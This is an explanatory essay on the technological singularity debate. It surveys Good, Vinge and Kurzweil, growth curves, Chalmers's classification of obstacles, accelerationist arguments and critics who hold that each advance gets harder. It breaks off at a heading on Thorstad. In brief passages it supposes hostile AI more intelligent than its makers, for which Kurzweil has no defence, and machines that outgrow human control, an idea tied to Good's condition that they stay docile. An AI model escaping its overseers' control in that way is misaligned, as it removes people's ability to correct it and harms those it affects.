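# Costs and risks of rapid technological progress in the debate over a technological singularity

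## What a singularity would be, and how a cost or a risk can count against it

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technology changes so fast that people as they now are can neither predict nor control the results. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows past every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the word's application to history to a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam described in 1958, in which John von Neumann said that ever faster progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

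The debate that followed concerns both whether progress will keep accelerating and whether it should. Critics who point to the costs and risks of fast progress sometimes address the first question, sometimes the second, and often do not say which. Sorting their objections requires being clear about the forecast, because its best-known advocates predict different things.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

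The oldest detailed version of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than its makers could, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The process behind it, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition Chalmers omits when he quotes the passage. Good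 nonetheless opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one before the year 2000.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, was more concerned with what forecasters could predict. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence through AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain, after which "our models must be discarded". He had noticed that science-fiction writers who extrapolated from real technology could not see past a certain point in the future, and that this point had once seemed millions of years away but now seemed close. Fast progress alone would not qualify as a singularity. Without superhuman minds, he expected only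 a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He held that technology accelerates because each generation supplies the tools for the next, and that people will merge with their machines along the way. On his account, the singularity is the steep part of a smooth curve. Growth rates stay finite and look like a rupture only to someone who has not been enhanced. He expected that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. That forecast is usually dated to 2029, and the online forum LessWrong records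 his date for the singularity as 2045.

The mild forms of these ideas support one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, pointed out in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that the strong forms contradict one another. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099. Vinge's view implies that nobody can do this, because it requires predicting what a mind greater than one's own will do. Good's view implies that the curve itself is wrong, because progress would speed up sharply once the designers think at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. Kurzweil still borrows from both men. He relies on self-improving machines to keep the acceleration going after unaided humans can no longer follow it, and he concedes that seeing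 past the event is difficult, though not, he thinks, impossible.

The disagreement matters because an objection can defeat one version but not another. A slowdown in chip improvement would seriously weaken a forecast based on smooth hardware curves, but it would weaken Good's argument much less, because that argument needs only that better designers produce better designers. Chalmers, who reserves the word "singularity" for Good's version, thought in 2010 that the main bottleneck was software, and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide to when a singularity might happen.

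### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

"Acceleration" can refer to several different curves. In exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles each period reaches 32 after five periods and 1,024 after ten. Kurzweil illustrates how easily people overlook this growth with the example of a lake where the lily pads double every few days. The owner leaves for a few weeks when the pads cover less than 1 per cent of the water. Seven doublings multiply their area by 128, and he returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead.

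The doubling also has to stop at the lake's shore. Growth that begins like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling follows a logistic curve, or S-curve. With a start of 1 and a ceiling of 1,000, its formula is 1,000/(1 + 999 × 2^(−t)), where t counts the periods. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. The hyperbola 1/(1 − t/10) takes five periods to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, and it becomes infinite at t = 10.

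| Period | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Hyperbola 1/(1 − t/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 2 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | infinite |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | none |

At period five, the exponential curve is at 32 and the logistic curve is at 31, a difference too small for any realistic measurement to detect. The gap is still small enough to argue about at period seven, and the curves become easy to tell apart only around period ten, when the logistic curve is half as high as the exponential. So a long record of past doublings is weak evidence that no ceiling exists. Knowing what sets the ceiling, or finding that each step already takes more effort than the last, would be better evidence.

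The hyperbola is deceptive in the other direction. At period nine it is by far the lowest of the three, and it overtakes the exponential only in the last hundredth of a period before ten. An argument that Yudkowsky made in 1996, and that Chalmers quotes, describes this kind of growth. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of their designers' working time. Once the designers are AI systems running on those computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. If this pattern continued without end, infinitely many doublings would fit within four years.

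Physics rules out the infinity, and hardly anyone defends it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, treats a predicted infinity as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before that date. A hyperbola could still fit actual progress across a very wide range of capability before it fails. The paper also discusses curves between the exponential and the hyperbola, such as the double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. Such a curve outgrows every ordinary exponential but has a finite value at every date. Kurzweil claims that computing grows this way, so he can speak of a singularity without anything becoming infinite.

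### Reasons to doubt and reasons to fear

Critics raise different kinds of costs and risks, and fertiliser can illustrate each. A side effect is an unintended harm from the ordinary use of a technology. Even when every farmer follows the instructions, fertiliser washes off fields into rivers, where it feeds algae and the fish die. A dual-use hazard is the danger that people will use knowledge or tools made for good ends to do harm. Ammonium nitrate is a fertiliser for wheat, but people have also used it to make truck bombs. Diminishing returns occur when each further unit of effort yields less progress than the one before. For example, the first sack of fertiliser on a poor field raises the harvest a good deal, while a fifth adds hardly anything.

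If the question is how fast harvests will grow, the disappointing fifth sack is direct evidence. The dead fish and the truck bomb, however terrible, are relevant only if they lead to something else that affects harvests, such as an explosion destroying the factory, a government rationing the product, or farmers no longer wanting to use it.

Diminishing returns bear directly on the forecast of a singularity because they concern the pace of progress. A hazard bears on the forecast only if it changes that pace, by causing a disaster, prompting restrictions or weakening people's will to continue. Other hazards are reasons to fear a singularity, but they don't make one less likely.

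Fearing a singularity is different from doubting that it will happen. Vinge counted human extinction among the possible results and suspected that it might not even be the most frightening one, but he still held that if a singularity can happen, it will. At a 2003 conference on the next fifty years of biology, Kurzweil found that he and Bill Joy, a computer scientist whose proposal to give up some lines of research is discussed in later sections, were almost alone in expecting exponential change. They disagreed about what that change would mean for humanity, not about whether it would come, so it misreads both men to cite Joy's fears as evidence against Kurzweil's forecast.

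### Chalmers's obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers offers the most careful scheme for classifying objections. He breaks Good's argument into steps: there will be AI of at least human level, then AI more intelligent than any human, then AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The last step depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Each way the explosion could fail can then be classified by the part of the argument it undermines.

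Structural obstacles are failures of the self-amplifying process itself. Human intelligence might already be near the upper limit of what is possible, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point, whereas steady gains of 10 per cent would increase it a hundredfold in forty-nine generations. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he doubted that they would set in early, because quite small differences in ability between human designers seem to produce very large differences in what they design.

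Vinge had already described how a structural failure might look from outside. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work needed for further gains. He thought that people would probably remember the period as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

A correlation obstacle arises when a capacity amplifies itself but the capacities people care about do not rise with it. For example, machines might become ever better at programming without becoming better at science, war or peacemaking.

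Chalmers calls manifestation obstacles "defeaters". A defeater prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. He keeps the definition narrow because, if the word covered anything that could prevent a singularity, the claim that there will be one absent defeaters would be almost trivial. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war, a nanotechnological accident or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are disinclination, where people or machines do not want to build the next system, and active prevention by legal, financial or military means.

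On this scheme, diminishing returns are part of the structure of the process rather than a defeater, because they would occur even in a peaceful world where everyone wanted a singularity. Rising expense is harder to classify. It is a structural obstacle if each advance costs more because the problems are getting harder, but a situational one if the problems are no harder and money or electricity runs short. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry here, and the evidence on chips and drug research will not always fall clearly on one side.

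A hazard can count against a singularity as a defeater, but the standard is fairly demanding. An accident that kills many people is a defeater only if it damages the capacity or willingness to do research. A ban is a defeater only if it holds wherever the research could continue. Vinge thought no ban would, because automation gives such a large competitive advantage that forbidding it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. When Chalmers discussed the matter with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, the consensus was that their government would not try to prevent human-level AI, since that would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. A danger can therefore speed research up as well as slow it down. Chalmers nevertheless judged motivational defeaters the most likely kind, though he thought it far from obvious that there would be any.

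How much delay would refute a prediction of a singularity depends on how much time the prediction allows. An accident followed by fifteen years of tight regulation could make Kurzweil's date of 2045 wrong, but it would scarcely affect the argument of Chalmers, who allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each step after it.

### Four positions

Accelerationists, who forecast continued acceleration and usually welcome it, hold that progress outpaces its costs, because better technology repairs the damage done by earlier technology and pays for the next advance. A second group holds that each advance is harder than the last; the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind the forecast are scientifically implausible. A third group, including Joy, largely accepts the forecast but sees the dangers as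 a reason to hold back. A fourth group holds that harm itself slows progress, because accidents and public alarm lead to rules. Only this group treats a hazard as evidence about how fast technology will advance.

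## The view that progress outruns its costs

Accelerationists need a reason to think that costs will not catch up with progress, and the most detailed one is Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of his forecasts, describes the law as a claimed proof that the singularity is inevitable, not merely likely.

### The law of accelerating returns

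In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) extends his point about tools to every evolutionary process, biological as well as technological. He argues that each stage takes less time because it uses the methods of the last. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gives the example of computers. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas later engineers use computers that work out many details of the next design. Spending creates a second feedback, because people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and so its growth rate also rises. The computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s, but by 2005, Kurzweil noted, its revenue exceeded a trillion dollars a year and its research budgets had risen accordingly.

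Any single method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. Computing has had five: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could go no further, and then the transistor, which already had a niche in radios, replaced them. Kurzweil thinks this happens regularly because researchers look for a new method as the current one nears its limit. Together, the successive S-curves form one continuing exponential.

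Critics of exponential forecasts often cite the rabbits that multiplied in Australia until they ran out of food and space. Kurzweil accepts that each technological paradigm reaches a limit of this kind, and in 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. But he argues that the whole sequence of paradigms would stop only if something they all need ran out. He names two such resources: the tools left by earlier stages, which keep improving, and the variety supplied by human ingenuity and changing markets. He concedes that matter and energy can hold only so much computation, but he doesn't expect to reach that limit this century.

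This is a good answer to anyone who treats the end of Moore's law as the end of progress in computing, but it does not establish that a successor technology will always arrive in time. Four changes of technology in one industry are a small sample, and other industries have gone much longer without a successor. Airliners cruise at about the speed they reached in the 1960s, and Concorde, which flew twice as fast, left service in 2003 without a replacement. In 2001 Kurzweil applied his law of accelerating returns to all of technology, but in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he narrowed it to information technologies such as computing, so the lack of faster airliners no longer counts against it.

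The accelerationist case is most concrete on expense. In *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril*, a 2005 lecture, Kurzweil (2006) considered the worry that an industry must shrink if its prices halve every year. He replied that spending on electronics and information technology had grown by 18 per cent a year for fifty years, because each fall in price opened new uses. Hardly anyone would have bought an iPod at $10,000. If prices halve each year while spending rises by 18 per cent, customers buy about 2.4 times as much as they did the year before, and their money pays for the next round of research.

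His favourite case outside computing is the Human Genome Project. It was planned to take fifteen years and began in 1990, when a year's work had covered one ten-thousandth of the genome. He says that sceptics were still predicting failure after ten years, with about 2 per cent done, but that the project finished on time, because going from 2 per cent to the whole genome took fewer than six doublings.

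### Testing the law against its own equations

The 2001 essay also states the law mathematically. Kurzweil assumes that V, the computing power a fixed sum buys, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Each then grows in proportion to its own size, and so exponentially. He next adds N, the spending on computation, which also grows exponentially, and makes the growth rate of W proportional to N × V. The correct solution is a double exponential, as he says, but the formula he prints simplifies to a constant raised to a multiple of t². That grows faster than an ordinary exponential and far more slowly than a double one.

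The first assumption, that computing power is proportional to knowledge, matters more than the slip. Kurzweil calls it conservative because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. But the equations don't account for problems becoming harder once engineers have solved the easy ones. Because Kurzweil assumes that returns do not diminish, the model cannot be evidence that they don't.

Kurzweil's later figures allow a better test, and they show continued exponential growth but not a continued rise in the growth rate. He fitted twentieth-century prices with a separate formula, a true double exponential. If extended, it implies that computing power per dollar should have multiplied by about 220,000 between 2005 and 2023. His 2024 book reports a gain of about 11,200 times after inflation, which fits the doubling time of about sixteen months that he gives there. In the essay, the doubling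 time had fallen from three years before 1950 to two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and then to one year by about 2000, so it has since lengthened when it should have kept falling. The two series may not use the same machines throughout, but a twentyfold gap is too large for that alone to explain.

Kurzweil extends the law from computing to technology as a whole, estimating that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He concludes that the twenty-first century will produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This figure follows if progress runs at twice that rate in the first decade, four times in the second, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 15,000. A bigger problem is that there is no agreed way to measure a year of progress.

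In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the world would make twenty years of progress in the fourteen years to 2014, and the same again in the next seven. The historian Michael Bess objects in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that this reasoning soon becomes absurd if the pattern continues. If the intervals kept halving forever, they would add up to twenty-eight years from 2000, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil denies that any growth rate becomes infinite, so the halving must stop at some point, but he gives no rule for when.

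### The dispute over the historical chart

Kurzweil's best-known evidence that acceleration is older than computers is his chart "Countdown to Singularity". For each milestone in the history of life and technology, it plots how long ago the event happened against the time until the next one. With both axes in powers of ten, the points lie close to a straight line. The first gap, from the origin of life to cells, is two billion years, and the last, from the personal computer to the World Wide Web, is fourteen years.

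The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had chosen many of the early events arbitrarily. The chart gives this some support. Its biological entries include reptiles, mammals, primates, the ape superfamily, the human family, the genus *Homo* and *Homo sapiens*, which are successively smaller groups leading to humans. A group cannot be older than a larger group that contains it. Among the later entries, the telephone, electricity and radio share one point, while the computer and the personal computer get one each. Grouping the events differently would change the gaps between them.

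Kurzweil had answered this charge of selection in the 2005 book. He combined fifteen lists of key events, from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the points formed a thicker band along the same line. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped the events into twenty-eight clusters, which showed the same progression. Modis favours a logistic curve, which the next section covers. In the 2005 lecture, where he counted fourteen lists, Kurzweil added that most of the compilers had not even discussed acceleration. Two of the fifteen lists in the book carry Modis's name, so the lists were not all independent of his later analysis.

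The reply shows that Kurzweil did not place the points to suit himself. But the compilers all lived recently and know the recent past in more detail, so they share a bias that the reply cannot remove. If a chronicler recalls one great event from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, one from 1,000 and one from 100, the gaps between them are 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years. These gaps form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, whatever the true pace of history was.

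Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made a related objection in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Because the chart measures time backwards from the present, the line runs towards "now" whenever someone draws it. A chronicler in 1500 who remembered events in the same way would have predicted a singularity in about 1500. A straight line on this chart, with gaps that shrink in proportion to the time left, is the hyperbola described in the previous section, and it becomes infinite at the chart's zero. For the 2005 version, that is around 2005, four decades before Kurzweil's own date for the singularity.

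Kelly's objection seems to me decisive against the chart as a way of dating anything.

It weakens the law itself much less, because computing prices and sequencing costs are measured and don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones.

The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter raised a different doubt, that human brains might be too weak to understand themselves. He compared them to a giraffe's brain, which closely resembles a human one but cannot understand itself. Kurzweil answered that scientists had already modelled about two dozen regions of the brain, and that simulations of some of them performed much like the originals in tests of hearing and skill learning. He added that the genome, which holds the brain's design, contains at most about 100 million bytes once compressed. AI development has since largely bypassed this dispute. Developers trained the large language models that Kurzweil cites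 in 2024 on vast amounts of text, without first working out how the brain works.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

Kelly's point about "now" also applies to announcements that the great change is under way. In 2001 Kurzweil compared the growth of computing to grains of rice that double with each square of a chessboard, and placed computing at the middle of the board, where the numbers become alarming. In 2005 he wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", and in 2024 that it had entered the sharply steepening part in the early 2020s. An exponential curve has no knee, because the place where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis.

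Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff has started and that humanity is past the event horizon, a term for the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. His main reason is that AI already helps researchers build better AI. He calls this a larval form of recursive self-improvement, but admits that no system yet rewrites its own code unaided.

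Whether Altman is right depends on the definition of a singularity. Good's definition requires machines that design their successors, but Altman says only that people design them with machine help, as computer designers have done for decades. Vinge's requires a future that nobody can foresee, yet Altman's essay predicts AI systems with novel insights for 2026 and useful robots for 2027. The claim fits Kurzweil's smooth curve best, but no particular year on a smooth curve is the beginning. Kurzweil has kept to his original dates, but his estimates of the size of the change have varied. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as expecting intelligence to multiply a billionfold by 2045, while his 2024 book puts the gain in the millions.

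### How Kurzweil treats danger

Kurzweil acknowledges the hazards of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), a reply to Joy, he says that he helped bring them to Joy's attention. He thinks the hazards matter almost entirely for deciding what people should do, and will scarcely affect the pace of technological progress. In the 2005 lecture, he observed that fifty million people died in the Second World War and that the conflicts of the twentieth century, if anything, sped technology up.

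His first argument against stopping is that giving up bioengineering because somebody might misuse it would mean telling millions of people with cancer that no new treatment is coming. Two centuries ago, he adds, 99 per cent of humanity lived short, poor and disease-filled lives that few people would now choose. He also thinks a broad ban would fail. Nanotechnology, for instance, results from a general trend towards smaller devices across many separate projects, and he argues that a ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with terrorists. "This is a race, and there is no alternative," he concluded in a remark preserved in the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003).

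He does accept narrow bans, which he calls fine-grained relinquishment. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that researchers should not build devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Another safeguard, the broadcast architecture, would keep the copying instructions on a central server, so a device cut off from the server could not copy itself.

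These positions conflict somewhat. Terrorists who would ignore a broad ban would also ignore a narrow one, and Kurzweil admits that ethical guidelines are not foolproof and that a determined person could defeat the broadcast architecture. The better argument for narrow bans is that they leave responsible scientists the knowledge they need to build defences.

Confidence in those defences depends largely on Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses. Early alarmists predicted that self-copying programs would destroy computer networks. The viruses became more sophisticated, but programmers countered each new one within hours or days, and the networks survived. In 2000 Kurzweil put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. In 2005 he said that the benefit was hundreds of times greater than the damage, which is a less favourable ratio. He offered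 no calculation for either figure. He answered the objection that computer viruses do not kill by saying that this strengthens his case, because more people are willing to release a non-lethal virus and society takes less trouble to stop it.

The reply does not account for damage that a quick repair cannot undo. A company can restore its files from a backup after an attack, but a vaccine cannot help people who died before it was ready. Kurzweil himself thought defences against software viruses worked well partly because no regulator had to approve them. He pointed out that new medicines have to pass official tests, while a bioterrorist's virus does not. He therefore called for a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop defences against biological viruses, warning that somebody could already make one that threatened human existence.

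Each technology he proposes as a defence also needs a further defence against it. He expects nanotechnology to protect people from engineered diseases, and intelligent machines to protect them from hostile nanotechnology. The second defence is a problem because, to match self-copying devices, it would eventually have to copy itself too, and in its early stages it would look just like an attack. He has no technical defence against hostile AI more intelligent than its makers. He hopes that AI will grow out of an open and democratic society and take on its values, but he says this is not foolproof. Though he is the most optimistic of the forecasters, he does not claim to know that progress will outrun its worst possible harm, and in 2024 he wrote that human survival is in question if people fail to meet these challenges.

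### Andreessen, effective accelerationism and Buterin

Later accelerationists have mostly been less cautious. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) present it as a challenge to prevailing pessimism about technology. Jones (2023) highlights its vision of 50 billion people settling other planets, and Meyer (2023), in his headline, describes it as "both political and utopian", despite Andreessen's denials.

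Andreessen makes a stronger version of Kurzweil's point about lives. He holds that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI would have prevented, and he calls those deaths a form of murder. He names the precautionary principle, the rule that developers should show a technology to be safe before they release it, among the enemies of progress. He also calls for deliberate acceleration to make sure that the law of accelerating returns comes true. A trend that needs this kind of political campaign is not inevitable, and Andreessen mainly offers advice rather than adding it to a forecast as Kurzweil did.

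Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, gives similar advice for different reasons. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy, and that civilisation should therefore grow as fast as it can. Even if the physics is right, the conclusion does not follow, because the fact that a process tends to happen is no reason to think it good. And if physics guaranteed this growth, there would be no need to campaign for it.

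Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agrees that technology has done far more good than harm and that delay does harm. But he distinguishes technologies that make attack easier from those that make defence easier, and he wants people to speed up the defensive kind first, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software. He calls this d/acc, with the d standing for defence, decentralisation and democracy. Kurzweil had called for more emphasis on defence in 2005, but Buterin makes it the organising principle, and he does not expect the profit motive alone to put technologies in the right order.

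Buterin's proposal depends on telling the two kinds apart, which is hard where the same knowledge serves both, as it does in much of biology. It also depends on defence having enough time. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he accepted that it might not, and suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

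## The view that each advance gets harder

Kurzweil's equations leave out diminishing returns. A second group of critics thinks these are normal in research, and in problem-solving generally, and will end the acceleration well before a singularity. Their evidence ranges from Roman taxation to computer chess and varies a good deal in quality.

### Complexity as a cost

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter gave the idea its most general form in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists, laws and layers of administration that all cost something to maintain. Because they tend to try the cheap and effective solutions first, later ones bring less benefit per unit of cost. Rome's early conquests paid for themselves in plunder, but once the empire ran out of rich neighbours, it had to support its garrisons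 from each year's harvest. Emperors first paid for emergencies by putting less silver in the coins. Later they enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and raised taxes to fund both, until many of their subjects had little reason to defend the empire. Tainter applied the same reasoning to research, where specialised knowledge comes later than general knowledge and costs more to acquire.

A society can still gain from spending more when returns are falling. If a second hundred officials bring half the benefit of the first hundred, employing them is worthwhile as long as they cost less than that benefit. Tainter also described how a society can escape diminishing returns, citing the economic historian Richard Wilkinson's account of how England turned to coal as its forests shrank. Coal was harder to obtain than wood, and the mines flooded, so engineers built steam engines to pump out the water.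 Those engines later powered an industrial revolution. Tainter thought that modern societies would need another new source of energy to avoid decline, but his theory gives no way to tell whether one will arrive. Kurzweil disagrees with him on this point, because he expects a new paradigm whenever an old one runs out.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves applied a similar argument to the mind in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for *Technology Review*. They argued that faster hardware would not bring a singularity without comparable advances in software, which would require a deep understanding of how brains produce thought. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow this work, because the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. A memory chip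 repeats one simple unit billions of times, but evolution has shaped each structure in the brain separately, so understanding one gives only limited help with the next. Allen and Greaves did not call a singularity impossible, but they expected that people at the end of the century would still be wondering whether it was near.

Kurzweil replied the same month. To show that software also improves quickly, he cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. He also repeated his argument that the genome is too small to specify a separate design for every part of the brain. The planning problem is a single, favourable example, and nobody can learn how to read the genome from its size. The later success of language models is a stronger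 reply to Allen and Greaves than Kurzweil's, because a brake on neuroscience did not stop AI. Their article leaves open whether AI research has a brake of its own.

The philosophers Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti reached a similar conclusion in *The Slowdown Hypothesis* (2012). They find none of the philosophical objections to human-like AI compelling, but they read the recent history of neuroscience and AI as a sign that progress towards human-like systems slows down as researchers get closer. In the year the chapter appeared, however, a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the advances that led to present systems. A forecast based on the recent past is equally fragile whether it predicts a slowdown or an acceleration.

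### Counting inventions and milestones

In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, examined whether innovation was slowing by counting innovations. He took about 7,200 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year for every billion people, the same as in 1600. In the United States, patents per person peaked in 1915. From the shape of the curve, Huebner estimated that humanity had already made about 85 per cent of the innovations that would ever be economically worthwhile, and that by 2024 the rate would be back at the level of the Dark Ages.

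Huebner's result looks dramatic mostly because he divides by population. In 1600 the world had somewhat more than half a billion people, so seven innovations per billion people came to about four a year. In 2005 it had 6.5 billion, and the same rate came to about forty-five. By Huebner's own figures, technology was advancing more than ten times as fast in 2005 as in 1600. His count does suggest that each innovation now takes more people, which is consistent with diminishing returns, but most of those people were never trying to invent anything. A better measure would divide progress by research effort, as economists have done for chips and drugs in work covered in a later section.

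John Smart, who ran the Acceleration Studies Foundation, objected to the count itself. He argued that computers are taking over innovation from people, which makes it less visible. Computers help to design a modern car, organise its supply chain and run the factory, and each of these systems contains many small improvements that no historian would list as an event. This is plausible, but it makes the accelerationist view hard to test, because its supporters could interpret any fall in visible innovations as a rise in hidden ones.

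Modis, whose clusters of historical events appeared in Kurzweil's defence of his chart, used the same clusters to argue against him. Modis assumes that his twenty-eight milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, are equally important, and he defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. Milestones that follow one another quickly must then each add a lot of complexity. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the results, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. Both fitted about equally well except at the latest point, which the exponential overestimated. But Modis dates the internet to 1995, and the two curves gave very different dates for what would follow it.

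| Milestone after the internet | Exponential forecast | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

For a conference in Prague in September 2021, Modis checked the forecasts. The exponential curve had predicted five milestones by then, but he could find none comparable with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) takes this as confirmation that change is near its peak and will soon begin to slow.

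The check no longer holds in that form, because Modis now counts a new milestone. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) accepts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone on a level with the internet and the transistor. This is still a bad result for the exponential curve, which predicted five milestones rather than one, but the logistic curve was wrong too. The logistic curve predicted that the next milestone would come thirty-eight years after the internet, and the exponential curve predicted fourteen. By his dating, it came after twenty-eight. His new fit puts the next milestone in about 2050 and the one after that between 2085 and 2092.

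A more basic problem with the test is that Modis refuted a forecast Kurzweil never made. The gaps between milestones on his exponential curve shrink by about half each time, so they add up to a finite period, and the curve implies infinitely many milestones by about 2022. That forecast follows from the chart, but Kurzweil's own date is 2045.

Modis raises the objection that people remember recent events better, so the acceleration may not be real. He answers that the greatest events are unlikely to be forgotten, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance. But the logistic curve has three adjustable constants, and six points are very few for choosing them and then predicting the next century.

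Modis has had trouble with this method even for internet use, an easier case because it has a known ceiling: no more than 100 per cent of people can be online. Nobody knows of such a ceiling for technology as a whole. As Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the debate by two political scientists, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent of the population. In the United States it has reached about 92 per cent and is still rising, though Modis had presented his figure as notional. Kurzweil says that he and Modis differ only about how long the S-curves will take to level off, and fitting an S-curve provides poor evidence on that point.

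### Fast computers and slow growth

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon measures the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, which economists use as a rough gauge of innovation. In the United States, this part averaged 1.89 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.57 per cent from 1970 to 1994. Computers and the internet raised the rate to 1.03 per cent for the next ten years, after which it fell to 0.40 per cent. At 0.40 per cent a year, productivity rises by about a fifth in fifty years, whereas at 1.89 per cent it multiplies by about two and a half.

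Gordon argues that the greatest improvements can happen only once. A city that has given every house running water, electric light and a sewer cannot do so again, and later inventions have changed a narrower part of life. Other economists, including Erik Brynjolfsson, answer that the benefits of a general-purpose technology arrive late. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they rebuilt their factories around them. Official statistics also leave out much of the value of free online services. Electricity is a real precedent for such a delay, but people who expect late benefits can always say that another ten years are needed.

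Another explanation, which Fisher and Severini say has some early support, is that slow innovation in one industry holds back every industry that depends on it. That would explain how chip capacity could double every two years while the overall economy slowed. Gordon's figures are strong evidence against the idea that exponential progress in computing automatically drives progress everywhere else, and in Chalmers's scheme they point to a correlation obstacle. They are much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, which would begin with machines improving machines and might not show up in national accounts until late in the process.

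### Thorstad's five reasons

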